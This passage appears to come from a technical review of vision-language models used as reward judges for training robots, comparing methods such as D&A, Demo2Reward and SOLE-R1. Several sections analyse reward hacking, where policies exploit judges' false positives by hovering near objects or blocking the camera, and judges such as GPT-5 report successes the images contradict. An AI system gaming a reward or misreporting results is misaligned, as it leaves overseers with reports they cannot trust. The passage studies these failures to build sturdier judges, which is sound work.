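Memmel and colleagues compared the two methods by training a real robot arm to put the fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded only 10% of the time. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and after training on those rewards the robot succeeded 5% of the time. D&A gave no reward for the cone, and success rose to 100% in about 90 minutes. The assessor's prompt probably helped, since it included an instruction not to accept a different object that could serve the same role.

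This is strong evidence that a judge's mistakes matter in training, though it comes from one task whose main failure is easy to identify. The training method was also as restrictive as in the RoboReward trials, so the robot had little opportunity to find new ways to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In two further trials, D&A scored recordings for a two-armed robot to learn from. In the first, the robot had to move a red book to a grey box. Imitating both the good and the clumsy attempts gave a success rate of 20%, and using D&A's scores raised it to 100%. In the second, the robot had to nudge out a particular book, grasp it and put it on the table. Plain imitation already had a competitive success rate but was slow, because it copied detours such as pulling out the wrong book first. Training on the 35% of recorded segments with the largest gains in D&A's score cut the average time of successful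 attempts from 28.5 seconds to 18.8.

### Three benchmarks and 28 models

The team also built D&A-Bench, a set of 54 videos of a two-armed robot, half of which show failures. Success on its 14 tasks depends on details, such as whether the robot weighs out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans or presses the enter key, and each instruction is worded ten ways. The table compares judges on this set and on RoboReward's benchmark, where the measure is average error on the five-point scale.

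| Judge | D&A-Bench, Kendall's $\tau$ (higher is better) | RoboReward's benchmark, average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Plain prompt with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |

On RBM-EVAL-OOD, D&A with GPT-6 Astra scored 0.714 and Robometer scored 0.648. D&A led all three benchmarks without training on robot data, but its margin on RoboReward's benchmark depends heavily on which models it is compared with. The larger RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.665 there, lower than D&A with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.5 without D&A, at its highest reasoning setting, had an error of 0.63, the same as D&A with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

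Across 28 models from four families, D&A's ranking on RBM-EVAL-OOD improved with the underlying model's capability, which the team estimated roughly by price per token. GVL improved more slowly, and TOPReward tended to get worse. One reason may be that many commercial models require a chat format for every prompt. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, adding that format cut the Qwen model's agreement with time from 0.945 to 0.500. Some commercial models also don't provide word probabilities.

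The size of D&A's advantage over a plain prompt is less certain than the upward trend. With Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium reasoning effort, D&A raised $\tau$ only from 0.499 to 0.517. At low effort, D&A reached 0.609, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from extra reasoning and that changing the reasoning effort can affect $\tau$ more than switching from a plain prompt to D&A.

Gemini 4 Argon achieved the best result on RBM-EVAL-OOD, 0.734, but it did about as well with a plain prompt. On D&A-Bench, the method still helped Argon considerably. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on videos from RBM-EVAL-OOD, the older benchmark. They note that Google promotes the model for this kind of work, and *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists "dense value functions and progress estimation" among its uses. Google's interest in the task doesn't show that it trained Argon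 on these videos.

General-purpose models have also outperformed specialised judges on FailBench, a benchmark of robot attempts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that detectors fine-tuned on failures did worse than every general VLM tested except the smallest. Training on examples of failure can help a given model, as it did with Robometer, but apparently doesn't always make up for a weaker starting model.

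### Where frontier judges stand

Liang and colleagues' November 2026 tests used newer models with fixed, simple prompts, but did not include D&A. When shown a video's frames in order, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three-quarters of cases. A random choice would have been right less than half the time.

The same models were much worse at detecting lost progress. The table shows the share of real losses each model detected and, after the slash, the share of its reported losses that were real.

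| Model | Comparing two frames | Seeing the frames in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% / 33% | 24% / 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% / 26% | 24% / 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% / 29% | 20% / 69% |

When shown the whole sequence, the models rarely raised false alarms but missed at least three-quarters of the losses. General-purpose models responded to drops and failed releases much more often than to misplaced objects. A misplaced object looks like success until the judge checks it against the instruction, a check that isn't needed to recognize a drop as a setback. D&A's written criterion requires this check, so it might reduce these errors, but nobody has tested it on this benchmark yet.

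### Written feedback for the next attempt

A small change to the assessor's prompt makes D&A explain what went wrong and what the robot should have done instead. For a robot that stopped at 14.8 grams of coffee, it recommended pouring until the scale read 16.

Memmel and colleagues tested this feedback on ten simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote code for the whole movement in advance and could try again up to 25 times. A starting position counted as solved if any attempt worked. The model solved 11.4% of starting positions without a record of earlier attempts, and 40.6% when given its earlier code and whether each attempt had succeeded. Adding D&A's written feedback raised this to 51.4%.

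The last step corresponds to about 54 more solved starting positions out of 500, too many to attribute to chance. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain depended on separating description from assessment, because the team did not compare D&A's feedback with comments from a plainly prompted model. It also provides little evidence about reward hacking, because the feedback guided a planner that rewrites code rather than a policy trained to maximise a score.

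### Cost, delay and the limits of description

Scoring one video with Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.7 seconds on average and cost 3.5 cents. Scoring 85 attempts on a real robot therefore takes about 34 minutes and costs about $3. Judging a simulated agent that needs 100,000 attempts would cost $3,500 and take 27 days if the calls ran one at a time. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) saves time and money by calling the VLM only for attempts that resemble expert behaviour. D&A also needs the complete video before it can describe any frame, so its reward can't stop a robot in the middle of a mistake.

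Its descriptions can still contain errors, and the reward can't distinguish between states that the descriptions don't distinguish. Memmel and colleagues name precise spatial relations and distances as weak points. For example, the peg in the Video2STL experiments tips over when it leans more than 11.8 degrees. A describer might write "leaning slightly" for both 11 and 14 degrees, and the assessor, which never sees the video, would have to give both the same score.

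## An agent that collected reward without finishing the task

D&A hides the instruction from the model that watches the video. Demo2Reward, which Gumbsch and colleagues released in June 2026, keeps a single judge and rewrites its instruction, using a few demonstrations to find wording that produces fewer false positives. They first ran an experiment without the rewriting.

The task was Assemble-Nut, in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, the judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, received the task description and five frames from the episode so far, and output 1 if the task was complete or 0 otherwise. In five training runs, the agents collected more and more reward but never put the nut on the peg.

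### From premature verdicts to reward hacking

The judge often signaled success too early, for example while the gripper was still lifting the nut. On clips from expert demonstrations, it rewarded 5.3% of those that ended before the task was complete but only 0.6% of those that ended afterwards.

An agent can exploit a false positive rate of 5.3% by staying in the misleading positions that an expert passes through quickly. If it reaches such a position at step 20 of a 100-step episode and the judge outputs 1 for as long as it stays there, it collects a reward of 80. If it instead finishes the task by putting the nut on the peg at step 50 and leaving it there, it collects only about 0.3 over the rest of the episode, at a reward rate of 0.6%.

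The agents failed even though they had demonstrations to learn from. They were trained with IBRL, a method designed for tasks where success is rare and described in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023). IBRL first trains one policy to imitate demonstrations, then trains a second by reinforcement learning. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimated value. Normally, this means the agent doesn't have to discover how to do the task by chance. Here the value estimates were based on the judge's rewards. Once those estimates were high for a position that the judge wrongly scored as success, they could lead the agent to reject the imitation policy's moves towards the peg.

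Querying the judge at every step makes this kind of hacking especially effective, because an agent can collect reward many times per episode from a single misleading position. In their main tests, Gumbsch and colleagues queried the judge only once, at the end of each episode. An agent can still exploit this setup, but it has to be in the misleading position when the episode ends. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that reward hacking is the main way general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail, so the problem is not limited to small open models.

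### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Demo2Reward does not retrain the judge. It searches for a better instruction before the agent starts learning:

1. A person collects a few demonstrations (three per task in simulation, ten on the real robot) and labels each time step as complete or not.
2. The system cuts each demonstration into prefixes: the first frame, the first two frames, and so on up to the whole video. A demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, each with the label of its last frame.
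3. The judge gives a verdict on every clip, using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives the instruction, one labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It explains the mistakes in a few sentences and writes a new instruction.
5. The judge gives a verdict on every clip again, using the new instruction. The system keeps the rewrite only if its score is higher, then returns to step 4.

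The search makes 100 such attempts. Cutting the videos into prefixes provides examples of unfinished tasks, so no one has to record failures. RoboReward similarly ends successful videos early.

The score for an instruction $p$ is

$$\hat O(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge leaves unrewarded, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it rewards. Because of the factor of 0.01, one percentage point of TNR counts as much as the entire range of TPR from 0 to 100%. With 300 unfinished clips, the search would give up almost a third of the recognised successes to remove one false positive. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this weighting because false positives do more harm in training than missed successes.

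The comparison in step 5 is a safeguard that the bi-level method for reward code lacked. The second VLM's explanations don't have to be right, because the system tests the new wording and not the reasoning behind it. Melcer and colleagues found that prompts can improve even when the feedback is wrong, and the same could be true here. No experiment compared these rewrites with ones written without the error rates and misjudged clips.

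### The instruction that never gives a reward

The scoring rule can favour a useless instruction over a good one. An instruction that leads the judge to answer 0 every time has a TNR of 100% and scores exactly 1. An instruction that recognises every success but also passes 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, so the search would replace it with the first. Like the constant reward that fits any demonstration, an instruction that never gives a reward is safe from hacking but teaches the agent nothing.

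Once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one. A rewrite scores above 1 only if it accepts some successful clips and almost no unfinished ones. The second VLM has to find that wording in one attempt, because the system discards intermediate rewrites.

Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times per task, five with an 8-billion-parameter model as the rewriter and five with a 32-billion-parameter one, and keep the instruction with the highest score. Because TNR can't exceed 100%, any score above 1 guarantees that the judge rewards at least some finished clips. Only one run needs to reach such a score, though none is guaranteed to. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours, but all ten can run at the same time.

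On the Stick-Pull task, the search started from an instruction with which the judge rewarded no clips, finished or unfinished. The best run still found wording with which the judge recognised 41.3% of the finished clips without any false positives. The table shows the judge's verdicts on the demonstration clips for four tasks, before and after the search.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded | Finished clips rewarded |
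|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The repair removed the false positives on every task, but the share of successes the judge missed varied. On NutAssembly-Square, where the false positive rate had been 1.4%, the judge no longer recognised four-fifths of the successes it had recognised before. On Assemble-Nut, it still missed about six in seven finished clips after the repair. Gumbsch and colleagues tried only a weight of 0.01, so a less extreme one might keep more of the successes.

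### How many rewards go to real successes?

In PickPlace-Can, a robot arm has to move a can into the right one of four containers. The effect of the new instruction on training depends on how often the agent succeeds. If $q$ is the share of attempts that succeed and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,\text{TPR}}{q\,\text{TPR} + (1-q)\,\text{FPR}}$$

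Suppose 2% of 1,000 attempts succeed, giving 20 successes and 980 failures. With the original instruction, the judge rewards all 20 successes and 26.1% of the failures (about 256), so only 7% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. With the new instruction, the judge rewards no failures, so its precision is 100%, but it rewards only about 14 of the successes and misses about six.

This calculation is only an illustration, because its error rates come from prefixes of expert demonstrations, not from an agent's own attempts. The 0% figure is also uncertain. Three PickPlace-Can demonstrations of about 115 steps each yield roughly 350 clips, and finding no errors in 300 independent unfinished clips would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The true rate could be higher, because neighbouring clips are almost identical and the search selected the instruction for making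 no errors on these same clips. The last column below shows the effect of a 1% false positive rate.

| Attempts that succeed | Precision with the original instruction | With the new instruction | With the new instruction, if 1% of failures pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 100% | 58% |
| 20% | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 79% | 100% | 99% |

An agent that starts from a good imitation policy may begin in the second or third row, which probably explains why some agents in the experiments below learned a little from the original instruction too.

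### Results in training

The main comparison used agents trained with IBRL on four Meta-World tasks, with ten training runs for each source of reward. With the true reward, agents reached a peak success rate of about 60 to 80%, depending on the task. With RoboReward 8B or RoboCLIP, they achieved no meaningful success on any task. With GVL or the judge using its original instruction, they did better on some tasks but still succeeded far less often than with the true reward. The rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40% (apparently percentage points), and brought it close to the level reached with the true reward on Coffee-Push, where the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine.

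Demo2Reward had an advantage in this comparison because it could try up to 1,000 rewrites per task against labelled clips, while the other methods received no such tuning. GVL and RoboCLIP received demonstrations, but not the labels that mark when the task was complete. A fairer test would have used those labels for every method, for example to choose a threshold above which GVL's percentages count as success.

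The competing methods also ran under conditions that may not have suited them. GVL used an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas its developers had used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gumbsch and colleagues were surprised that RoboReward failed, because its developers had used it to train real robots. They tried its original scores, rescaled scores and scores converted to success or failure, but none worked consistently. They suspect that a judge trained mostly on footage of real robots does not transfer well to this simulator. RoboCLIP's scalar products varied by up to a factor of 1,000 between successful demonstrations of the same task, which gives an agent little to learn from, so the experimenters had to rescale them before training.

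The experiments also used two tasks with human demonstrations from RoboMimic, another simulator. Training there takes much longer, so they compared only the true reward, the judge with its original instructions, and the judge with the rewritten ones. Agents trained with the new instructions did better on both PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square. NutAssembly-Square improved even though the judge, using the new instruction, recognised only 6.7% of the clips in which the task was finished. This supports the decision to prioritise avoiding false positives, at least for agents that begin with demonstrations and so have another source of successes.

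The new instructions also worked at least as well as the originals with RLPD, a learning method that draws half of every training batch from demonstrations. Repeating the search on two tasks produced different instructions but similar final success rates, so the results don't seem to depend on one lucky wording.

On two Meta-World tasks, adding a demonstration to the judge's prompt made the trained agents worse, as did asking the judge to explain its verdict. Replacing the judge with the larger 32-billion-parameter model brought no substantial improvement. The demonstrations were useful for testing candidate instructions. Every version of the judge was a Qwen3-VL model, so these experiments can't show how much a stronger model, such as those tested with D&A, would gain from a rewritten instruction.

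On a real Franka arm, the task was to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, agents trained with the rewritten instruction did as well as those trained with the true reward, and their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This result is encouraging, but the test was small. It covered one task with three training runs per reward, and the robot already held the lid and only had to move it a short distance. The "true reward" was also a proxy, since it checked whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position, not whether the lid covered the pot.

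### Instructions that fit three demonstrations

Some of the new instructions read like careful task descriptions. The one for Assemble-Nut requires the nut to sit fully on the peg with no visible gap, and says the judge should ignore partial placements. Others are wrong if taken literally. The new instruction for Stick-Pull refers to a red stick, although the stick is blue. Two alternative instructions for Box-Close, where the robot puts a cover on a box, require the robot to lift the box off the table, which is not part of the task.

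Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording leads to better verdicts than an accurate description would because it matches how the VLM perceives the scene. That may be true, but the search would also keep any wording that happens to separate finished from unfinished clips in three videos. Either way, a person can't check the judge by reading its instruction. For the real robot, the new instruction tells the judge to withhold reward if the gripper is still touching the lid. But the robot's actions were changes in position, and its success test did not require it to let go. If the robot kept hold of the lid, training could have succeeded only if the judge gave reward despite that part of its instruction.

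The instructions may also depend on details that exist only in the demonstrations. The main instruction for Coffee-Push requires a small green dot near the machine's spout, which real coffee machines don't have. The dot is probably the simulator's marker for the goal, since *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (2022) describes a green goal site in another Meta-World task. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the camera or lighting changes before training. They propose using several camera angles or penalising instructions that stray too far from the original, but have tested neither.

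### Labels, binary rewards and missing failures

Demo2Reward needs videos of the task done well, recorded with the same robot and scene as the training, and someone has to decide at which frame the task is complete. This is little work for three to ten videos, but it means that a clip downloaded from the internet is not enough.

The reward is also binary, so an agent that almost succeeds receives the same 0 as one that never moves. IBRL and RLPD can still learn from this reward because demonstrations lead the agent to its first successes. An agent that started from random behaviour might go a very long time without any reward, particularly if the judge misses most successes. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest extending the method to progress scores by choosing instructions whose scores rise with time in the demonstrations. That would bring back the problem with time labels, which are a weak basis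 for judging failed attempts.

More seriously, the tuning clips contain no failed attempts. Every unfinished clip shows an expert on the way to success, so an instruction can score perfectly without ruling out mistakes that experts don't make. For example, the original PickPlace-Can instruction asked for the can to go into "its corresponding container", while the rewritten one accepts any compartment. Because the expert always chose the right container, removing the stricter condition wouldn't lower the score. An agent that learned to drop the can into the nearest compartment could earn full reward.

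Agents do learn such mistakes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the judge. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which it opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Clips from demonstrations of the correct drawer would not have revealed this weakness in the judge.

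Even when the clips contain a type of failure, they may have too few examples of it. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested a VLM judge on a robot that was supposed to place a cube in a tray but was still holding it in the air. The judge accepted none of 160 attempts when the cube was above the tray's rim, but 148 of 160 when it was below the rim, which could hide the gap under the cube from the camera. An expert lowering a cube into a tray holds it below the rim for only a moment, so just a few prefixes would show this position, but an agent could end every episode there.

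## Training robots from random behaviour on a model's judgement alone

In most of the real-robot trials described so far, the policy could already do part of its task before it received the judge's rewards. The RoboReward and D&A trials adjusted an existing policy, and Gumbsch and colleagues gave their agents demonstrations. In *SOLE-R1*, which Philip Schroeder and five colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in May, the policy starts out moving at random and learns only from a VLM's progress scores. It gets no true reward, success signal or demonstration.

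Training a robot from random behaviour is a harder test for a judge than adjusting a competent policy. An arm that moves at random blocks the camera with its own gripper, knocks objects over and hovers where no expert would stop. The judge can misjudge any of these situations, and a policy trained on its errors has no demonstrations to correct it.

### From progress to reward

The judge, also called SOLE-R1, is a retrained version of Qwen3-VL 8B. At each step it receives the goal in words, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a few sentences about what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The start of the episode counts as 0, so a negative score means that the robot is further from the goal than when it began. The reward is

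$$r_t = \psi\,\text{clip}(p_t,\ -c,\ c)$$

where $c$ limits the size of the score and $\psi$ rescales it. The system can also query the judge less often than the robot acts and interpolate the rewards in between.

This formula rewards the robot at every step for its current level of progress. In a 20-step episode with $\psi = 0.01$ and $c = 100$, a robot that waits beside a can at a score of 40 and lifts it at step 15 receives 14 × 0.4 + 6 × 1 = 11.6. A robot that receives nothing for four steps, then holds a position that the judge wrongly scores as a finished lift, receives 16. Training would favour the second robot. If the reward were the change in progress instead, both robots would receive 1 in total, ignoring discounting. Schroeder and colleagues tried such a reward but found the simpler one sufficient. Their results therefore depend heavily on how rarely the judge scores a failure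 as a success.

### Training videos with deliberate mistakes

The judge was trained on 1.2 million pieces of written reasoning about progress, made from about 41,000 videos. The real videos come from Open X-Embodiment. As in ReWiND, their labels follow frame order, and reversed segments provide examples of lost progress.

Simulation allows more realistic mistakes. The team took expert demonstrations from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, and interrupted them with a burst of random actions. The recording then either ended or continued with the robot returning to a later point of the demonstration. The mistakes are spread about evenly across the stages of a task. Picking up an object and placing it has seven stages, so the judge trains on robots that never reach the object, robots that touch it without grasping it, and robots that drop it on the way.

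The simulator records where everything is, so the labels for these videos can use distances instead of time:

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,d_t^{\text{gripper–object}} + \beta\,d_t^{\text{object–goal}}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the gripper starts 30 cm from a cup, and the cup starts 50 cm from its shelf, so $y$ starts at 40. In a full demonstration, $y$ falls to 0. Once the robot has carried the cup to within 20 cm of the shelf, $y$ is 10 and the progress label $v$ is 0.75. If the robot then drops the cup and it rolls to 30 cm from the shelf and 10 cm from the gripper, $y$ rises to 20 and $v$ falls to 0.5, whereas a label based on time would have kept rising.

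Taken literally, the formula uses the minimum over the same recording. If the recording ends after the drop, the minimum is 10 and the moment just before the drop gets a label of 1, although the cup never reached the shelf. A judge trained on such labels would learn to give failed attempts the top score. The resulting judge rarely makes this mistake, so the team presumably rescaled by the complete demonstration.

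The written reasoning also comes from the labels. In simulation, a template turns the distances into sentences, for example saying that the gripper has moved closer while the object has stayed in place, and a VLM rewords them. For real videos, a VLM writes the reasoning after receiving the correct progress value. This works well for a reversed segment, where the video shows progress being undone. But if the robot pauses, the time-based label still rises, and the VLM may have to invent a reason.

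Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning and the score, along with a large set of general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning. The score is only a few characters of each answer, so this stage gives it little weight. The second stage used reinforcement learning on the judge itself. The model wrote eight answers for each clip, and training favoured those with a higher value of

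$$r = r_{\text{format}} + \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat p_t - p_t|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the model's score, $p_t$ is the label, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the error grows. The format term is worth at most 0.5 and the accuracy term at most 1.5. Robots trained with the judge succeeded more often in all four simulators when the judge had gone through this second stage.

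### Forty tasks from a random start

The experiments covered 34 simulated tasks (17 in Meta-World, 7 in ManiSkill, 6 in LIBERO and 4 in RoboSuite) and 6 tasks on a real Franka arm. The policy received images from two cameras and the arm's position. Each simulated result averages three training runs, while each real-robot result comes from a single run.

The policy reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini, even counting the better of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The *SOLE-R1* project page also lists seven specialised reward models for comparison, including TOPReward and Large Reward Models. These led to almost no success, except that Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND passed 40% on four Meta-World tasks. Robometer had worked well on a real arm that started from a competent policy, so a reward model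 that works for a competent policy can apparently be useless for a random one.

With only three runs per task, results near the 50% line are somewhat uncertain, but the gap of 24 to 7 is not in doubt. The rival models' prompts are a bigger concern, because better ones might have narrowed the gap. The team tested several prompt designs for GPT-5 and Gemini on ten simple Meta-World tasks and used the best, which showed only the external camera's current and previous frames. But the prompts limited both models to a few sentences of reasoning. Gemini's prompt also included a warning that the previous estimate might be wrong and an instruction to be cautious, while GPT-5's did not. On the real robot, the rival models judged only half the frames because they took eight to nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1.

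The judge's training videos included robots opening drawers and doors in RoboCasa, so the drawer and door tasks in other simulators mainly tested whether its judgement generalised to new scenes and robots. The policy also learned to slide a puck into a net and open a window, tasks that were less similar to those in the training videos.

The standard of success was lenient. An episode counted if the robot met the condition at any moment, even if it lifted a can and then dropped it. In three of the real-world tasks, the gripper also moved only within a 20 cm cube at a fixed angle, which makes it much easier to touch a strawberry or bump into a can by chance. Even so, the SOLE-R1 runs ended after two hours, which allowed only about 150 attempts per task at roughly 1,500 actions an hour.

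The team also used SOLE-R1 to steer SmolVLA, a pretrained robot policy, in cluttered scenes with ambiguous instructions. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while the policy learned nothing from a reward given only for success. Starting with a pretrained policy therefore does not guarantee good results when SOLE-R1 is the judge.

The paper is due to appear at NeurIPS 2026. Schroeder has since built a programming interface for robot reward models from this work. The team released the model, data and code, so others can rerun the comparison.

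### Measuring exploitation

A policy can fail because the judge rewards the wrong thing or because the rewards are too flat or noisy to learn from. To separate these cases, Schroeder and colleagues compared two quantities for each task. Perceived success is the judge's highest progress score in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same average calculated from the simulator's or experimenters' measure. They count high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking, and call the failure "signal-limited" if both are low.

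Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking, while most with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. In two hacked episodes, the judge gave 100% to a robot that had not done its task. GPT-5 wrote that the robot had "fully opened the cabinet drawer", and Gemini Robotics-ER wrote that the robot had taken hold of a container and was lifting it. Some policies learned to block the camera's view of an object, which the judge counted as lifting it. Others held the gripper close to the object, which it counted as a grasp.

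The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state of the object in the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
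| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first two causes mostly deprive the policy of reward, and the next two give it reward it hasn't earned. Unearned reward accounts for 24% of the failures with SOLE-R1 and 56 to 60% with the other judges. SOLE-R1 also had fewer failures. If the 100 rollouts were divided among the judges, each column covers at most a few dozen cases.

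Perceived success probably overstates hacking, because it takes the highest score in each episode. If a judge gives 19 frames a score of 10 and one frame 100, the episode's perceived success is 100%, even if the policy never learned to seek out that frame. Gumbsch and colleagues' test on Assemble-Nut is more direct because it tracked both rewards during training. The hand-reviewed cases make it likely that the policies trained on GPT-5's scores were exploiting them in the same way, but the plot alone doesn't prove it.

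The two categories can also miss partial exploitation. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often after training, yet it would count as having partly learned its task. The same effect appeared with RoboReward as the judge, and on a physical arm with policies trained on Robometer.

SOLE-R1 gave fewer unearned rewards and still taught far more tasks, so it did not resist hacking merely by withholding reward. But its caution could also hinder learning, because it tended to give low scores when the camera didn't show clearly whether the gripper held an object, and it gave little reward for near misses that could have led to success. It also overlooked brief events such as a button click, particularly when they fell between two queries. Some policies ended up hovering near an object or tapping a handle repeatedly, with low scores throughout.

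### What made the judge harder to exploit

The team retrained the judge without some of its ingredients and repeated the robot training with each version. The most informative version left out the recordings with random mistakes but kept the reversed videos, and reward hacking became much more common. Policies again found positions that only looked close to success, such as a gripper hovering beside a handle. Random actions often produce such near misses, which reversed videos lack.

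This strongly supports training judges on failed attempts, because the evidence comes from policies being trained to get high scores. In the Robometer experiments, reversed clips improved the ranking of attempts more than recorded failures did. Both results can be true if reversed clips help more with ranking ordinary attempts, and real mistakes matter more once a policy starts to exploit the judge. As Liang and colleagues point out, simulated mistakes are limited by the simulator's appearance and physics, and by the kinds of failure it can produce. Random actions are also unlikely to produce an error that looks deliberate, such as neatly placing the wrong object.

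Without the written reasoning, the policies learned less, mostly because the rewards became flatter. For long stretches, the score didn't respond to small but important changes, such as the fingers closing on an object. In this experiment, the reasoning mainly made the rewards more informative, and it was the training data that made the judge harder to fool. GPT-5 and Gemini also wrote out their reasoning, and it often described successes that had not happened.

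Leaving general spatial and temporal reasoning exercises out of the model's training lowered the robots' success and increased reward hacking. Without these exercises, the model was more sensitive to camera position and the scene's appearance, so it could more easily misclassify a partly hidden object as grasped.

The number of tasks learned also grew as the team increased the kinds of task in the robot videos from one to seven, with the amount of training held constant. Schroeder and colleagues call this a scaling law, but seven points are little evidence for one. Some of the growth may come from overlap with the test, since adding drawer videos should help with the test's drawer tasks.

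### Newer models and a simpler question

Stronger general-purpose models have come out since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they judge recordings better. Liang and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if progress was rising or falling in real robot videos. Their main measure scores rises and falls separately, combining the share a judge detects with the share of its reports that are right, and then averages the two scores. A judge that always answered "rising" would get about 0.47. SOLE-R1 scored about 0.51 with one camera and did better with several, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.63 when comparing two images at a time. SOLE-R1's advantage in training therefore does not come from tracking real robots' setbacks especially well.

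The team's test on recordings measured only agreement with the order of the frames, so it is weak evidence on this point. On videos from 50 datasets, SOLE-R1's agreement was higher than GVL's in nearly every case. Two of the datasets that the team singles out, Bridge and RT-1, were in SOLE-R1's training data. On DROID, which was not in the training data, agreement was 0.53 for SOLE-R1 and 0.04 for GVL.

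GPT-6.1 Sol scored better on recordings, but the robots in those videos had never trained on its rewards, so the score doesn't show that a policy trained from scratch would fail to exploit them. Repeating the 40 tasks with current models would settle the question, but it could be slow. GPT-5 and Gemini took eight or nine seconds per frame, which lengthened some real-robot runs to five hours.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (October 2026) argues that a VLM should not be asked for progress scores when the policy starts from scratch. Its system, VLMeg, uses a VLM without fine-tuning and asks it only whether the task is done. A video generator, adapted with a few expert clips, first produces a video of the task succeeding from the robot's current starting position. If the robot's attempt comes close to the end of that video, the VLM compares the attempt's closest frame with the starting image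 and the generated final image. Until then, a separate reward for following the generated video guides the robot.

In a test on closing a faucet, the VLM was right every time with the comparison images and 42% of the time without them. Its accuracy also depended on the choice of frame. It recognised only 20% of the successes when the arm's position was far from the expert's, but made no errors when the position was similar. VLMeg beat RoboReward, Robometer and two other progress judges on 12 Meta-World tasks and three real-world tasks.

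SOLE-R1 was not among those rivals, and the 24 tasks learned with it are evidence against the broader claim that progress scores can't guide a random policy. VLMeg also needs the help of expert videos of each task, and SOLE-R1 does not. VLMeg's separate reward for following the generated video can also be exploited, because a robot can collect it by imitating how success looks, even when the VLM correctly answers that the task isn't done.

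## Why a reward that fits recordings can fail in training

Training changes the policy, which changes the behaviour that the judge has to score. If the judge overrates some kind of failure, the policy learns to fail that way more often, so a scoring error that is rare in the recordings can affect almost every attempt. Training therefore causes a distribution shift, a change in the data between testing and use, and moves the policy towards the failures that the judge overrates most.

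### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 recorded attempts at a task, and the correct score is 1 for a failure and 5 for a success. One attempt succeeds, 989 clearly fail, and 10 are near-misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a handle. The judge scores every attempt correctly except the near-misses, which it scores as successes. Its mean error is 10 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04, which would put it far ahead of every model in the RoboReward ranking. Yet a policy that learned to produce only near-misses would get a 5 from the judge on every attempt, even though the correct score is 1.

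A standard formula shows how training could lead there. When training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi$, the best possible result is

$$\pi_r(x) \propto \pi(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}$$

Each kind of attempt $x$ becomes more common by a factor of $e^{\beta r(x)}$, after which all the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. The optimisation pressure $\beta$ is higher when the penalty is weaker. In the example, this gives:

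| Pressure $\beta$ | Near-misses | Real successes | Judge's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
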